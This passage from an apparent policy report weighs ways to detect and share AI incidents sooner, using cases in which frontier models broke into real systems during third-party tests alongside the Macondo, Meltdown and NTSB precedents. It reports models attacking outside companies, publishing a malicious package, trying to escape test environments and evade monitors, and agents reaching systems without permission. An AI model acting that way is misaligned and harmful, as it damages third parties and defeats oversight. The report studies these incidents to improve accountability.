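All four developers whose models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests belong to the Forum, but Irregular and Hugging Face do not. The Forum plans to extend the exchange to companies outside its membership, starting with other developers. Starting with contractors would be better if the aim is to learn of incidents sooner. The agreement is also limited in scope. It might cover a model's attack on a real company as evidence of a dangerous ability, but a contractor's badly configured network is neither a flaw in a model nor a threat to one.

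Irregular wants companies to agree in advance how they will share evidence such as transcripts. Negotiating this during an incident is hard because a transcript can contain a victim's stolen data and the reasoning of an unreleased model. Anthropic released the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, but had earlier withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

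Matching two incidents often takes much less than a transcript, and companies could compare a few identifying details without revealing them. Each company would run every server name, account name and credential in its evidence through the same keyed hash, which turns text into a code that is impractical to reverse without the key. It would then send only the codes to the shared body. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both submitted the code for the same storage account, the body could have told them to talk. Anyone with the key could guess likely server names and check whether their codes appeared, so companies would have to trust whoever kept it. Someone would also first have to recognise which details were worth submitting.

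Researchers have proposed a different kind of shared system, based on coordinated disclosure, the software industry's practice of reporting security flaws privately before publishing them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes extending this to any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, including behaviour that isn't a security problem. In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and others proposed adding a standard report form, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect.

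For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions, and only three systems let people report anonymously. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when a flaw probably affected both. People who found a shared flaw had to fill in a separate form for each company.

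Longpre and colleagues' tool requires only six answers, though it accepts up to 30. It turns them into a standard report that software can read, and the person reporting can send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped develop it. Nobody has yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

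The tool would have helped only partly in July 2026. It suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. Hugging Face would have had to send its evidence to every developer and rely on each one to search for it. The tool also keeps no central copy of reports, which protects unfixed flaws from attackers but means that one of the recipients would have to match two reports.

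The handling of two software security flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, shows how much depends on who belongs to the group that shares information. In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel and other chipmakers about these serious flaws, which affected most modern processors. A small group of large companies worked on repairs in secret for about seven months. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team before the news leaked in January 2018, and many smaller cloud companies also learned of the flaws from the press. The CERT Coordination Center, which exists to manage such cases, at first gave replacing the processor as the solution. The secrecy protected users while the large companies prepared, but it left the center unready to advise everyone else.

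Competing developers may worry that sharing will reveal trade secrets or break competition law. The Frontier Model Forum says it has designed its legal and technical arrangements to prevent both. Legal deadlines pose a harder problem. If contributing to the shared pool can start a reporting deadline or bring a penalty, companies will contribute less. But if information in the pool never starts a deadline, developers could share bad news there and not report it. One possible solution would be to prevent a warning from being used against the company that sent it, while still requiring a developer that learns from the pool about its own model's break-in to report it.

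### Investigators who can question every company

METR's work on the 2026 incidents depended on invitations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR wide access to its transcripts and let Anthropic employees share confidential information, but it could not grant access to Google's transcripts or require Irregular's engineers to answer questions. Anthropic and Irregular disagree about whether one test scenario was at fault or several. Settling this would require records from both companies and from Irregular's other clients, and no developer can grant access to all of them.

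The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, can demand such records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had built the fuselage. Within about a month the NTSB reported that the evidence pointed to four missing bolts. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that Spirit's staff could repair damaged rivets beside it. A photograph from Boeing showed the panel closed again with bolts missing. The investigators could follow the repair through both companies' records, although Boeing could not produce a document showing who had removed the bolts. The NTSB did not complete its final report until June 2025.

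The NTSB lets the companies involved supply technical specialists but keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. Researchers at RAND warned in a study from around 2000 that these specialists might favour their employers when large damages were at stake. METR has a similar problem because it needs developers to invite it back. An agency with its own budget and legal powers would depend less on the companies, though it would still need their experts to explain unfamiliar systems.

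Companies also fear that whatever they tell an investigator will reappear in a lawsuit. American law partly addresses this by barring the NTSB's accident reports, including its conclusions about the cause, from suits for damages. Victims can still use the underlying facts and gather their own evidence. This seems fair because engineers can discuss causes more freely, while their employer can still be made to pay for the harm. Reports on AI incidents would need similar protection, because Hugging Face, Irregular and OpenAI might all have claims against one another.

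Investigations usually begin after the harm, so they mainly help prevent later harm. The evaluators that the draft SAFE AI Act would place inside developers could work earlier, but they would see trade secrets every day. Turner's work also suggests that an outsider who works beside a company's staff for years may come to overlook the same things they do. Rotating the evaluators between developers would help prevent this and let them recognise faults they had seen elsewhere.

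### Contractors that depend on their clients

An evaluator that reports a client may lose that client, and could not easily find another because so few companies train models of this kind. Irregular had also raised $80 million from investors in 2025, according to EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence. That investment gave Irregular another reason to protect its reputation.

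A contract that requires the evaluator to report only to the developer does nothing about this, because the developer pays the evaluator. A legal duty helps because the evaluator can then tell its client that it had no choice. The duty would work best if it applied to every evaluator, so that developers could not hire one that kept quiet. Irregular warned its other clients in July 2026 without such a duty, but Anthropic had already found the problem and was about to publish it. An evaluator that discovered a fault alone would find it easier to stay silent.

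Fear of liability can keep victims, suppliers and business customers quiet too. The law could protect them from liability for reporting an incident, but not for the harm itself. The claims missing from Honda's reports show why this protection should also depend on reporting fully and on time.

Customers' privacy is easier to protect in a first report than in a later investigation. Longpre and colleagues found that developers mainly need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. A bank could send these details with the time of the incident and a description of the fault, without the customer's conversation. If the developer then needed the exact words, it could ask for an edited copy of the conversation.

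### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases included attempts to escape test environments, avoid monitors and take over websites. Many of the attempts had failed, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, which could not be completed without escaping, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

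Suppose that there were 30,000 such cases and that a first look at each took 20 minutes. The number of cases is a rough total, and the 20 minutes is invented. The work would take 10,000 hours, or about six people for a year. A large developer could easily staff that, but a small state office might struggle to. If a developer, a contractor and a cloud host each reported every case, the office would need about 18 people unless it could merge the duplicates.

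Duplicate reports are useful. If a contractor and a victim describe the same event from their own records, officials have better reason to believe it happened and may learn something from each account. Once companies knew they were reporting the same event, they could attach a shared reference number so that officials did not count one victim several times. Each report would also need to state its sources, so that officials did not mistake two copies of one announcement for independent evidence.

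Software can do some of the sorting, as it did in the wider of Anthropic's two searches, but the reporting threshold matters more. An authority does not need a report each time a model tries and fails to escape from a test designed to provoke the attempt, but it probably does need one whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission, even if nothing breaks. OpenAI's agents had done that by 26 May 2026. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, which would keep the number of reports down but would also have let OpenAI decide whether to report what its agents had done.

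### What each remedy would have changed

The signal dates in the table below come from the investigations and company accounts, but every entry in the last column is an inference. Each entry assumes that the companies would have obeyed the rule promptly, so it gives the most time the remedy could have gained.

| Case | Remedy | Signal, and who would have received it | How much earlier (inferred) |
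|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo | Contract | A laboratory test of about 13 April 2010 in which Halliburton's cement proved unstable, to BP | About a week before the blowout, instead of after it |
| Macondo | Report to an authority | The same test, to the federal offshore regulator | The same week, with little time to act |
| Macondo | Shared body | Transocean's near miss on another rig in December 2009, to BP and other rigs | Up to four months before the blowout, instead of two weeks |
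| Macondo | Investigators | The crew's slow response on 8 March, to both companies' managers | Up to six weeks before the blowout, if near misses led to investigations |
| Hugging Face | Contract | Hugging Face's discovery of the breach, to OpenAI as its customer | Up to three days before the public notice |
| Hugging Face | Report to an authority | The same discovery, which Hugging Face did report to law enforcement | No gain |
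| Hugging Face | Shared body | The server name and storage account, to OpenAI | Up to seven days before the companies compared evidence |
| Hugging Face | Investigators | The alert of 27 June, to evaluators working inside OpenAI | Up to 14 days before the first leak |
| Irregular | Contract | The open connection, to Irregular and Anthropic through checks before each test | About six months |
| Irregular | Report to an authority | The list of affected developers, to officials | About seven weeks before Google's public confirmation |
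| Irregular | Shared body | Anthropic's discovery of 24 July, to OpenAI | Up to five days |
| Irregular | Investigators | The January break-in, to Anthropic | One to five weeks, if they had started in late July |

In the AI cases, checking Irregular's network before the tests would have helped most. The check could have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents if someone had acted on the result. A notice clause alone would not have helped, because nobody had noticed the break-ins and Irregular would have had nothing to report.

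In the Hugging Face case, a shared body could have limited only the later damage at OpenAI. Preventing the breach would have required someone who read OpenAI's alerts in June, disagreed with the on-call staff, and had the authority to stop the test. An evaluator who could only write a report might not have finished it until after the break-in.

The extra week at Macondo is the least certain to have helped, because BP was willing to pump the cement without a result for the exact mixture and might have gone ahead despite a bad one. Transocean's near miss in December 2009 was more directly relevant, because the crew on that rig had relaxed after a successful pressure test, as the Macondo crew did after a test it believed successful. But apparently nobody on the Macondo rig read Transocean's own advisory about it, so a shared body that posted the same advisory in January would have needed a way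 to check which crews had read it.
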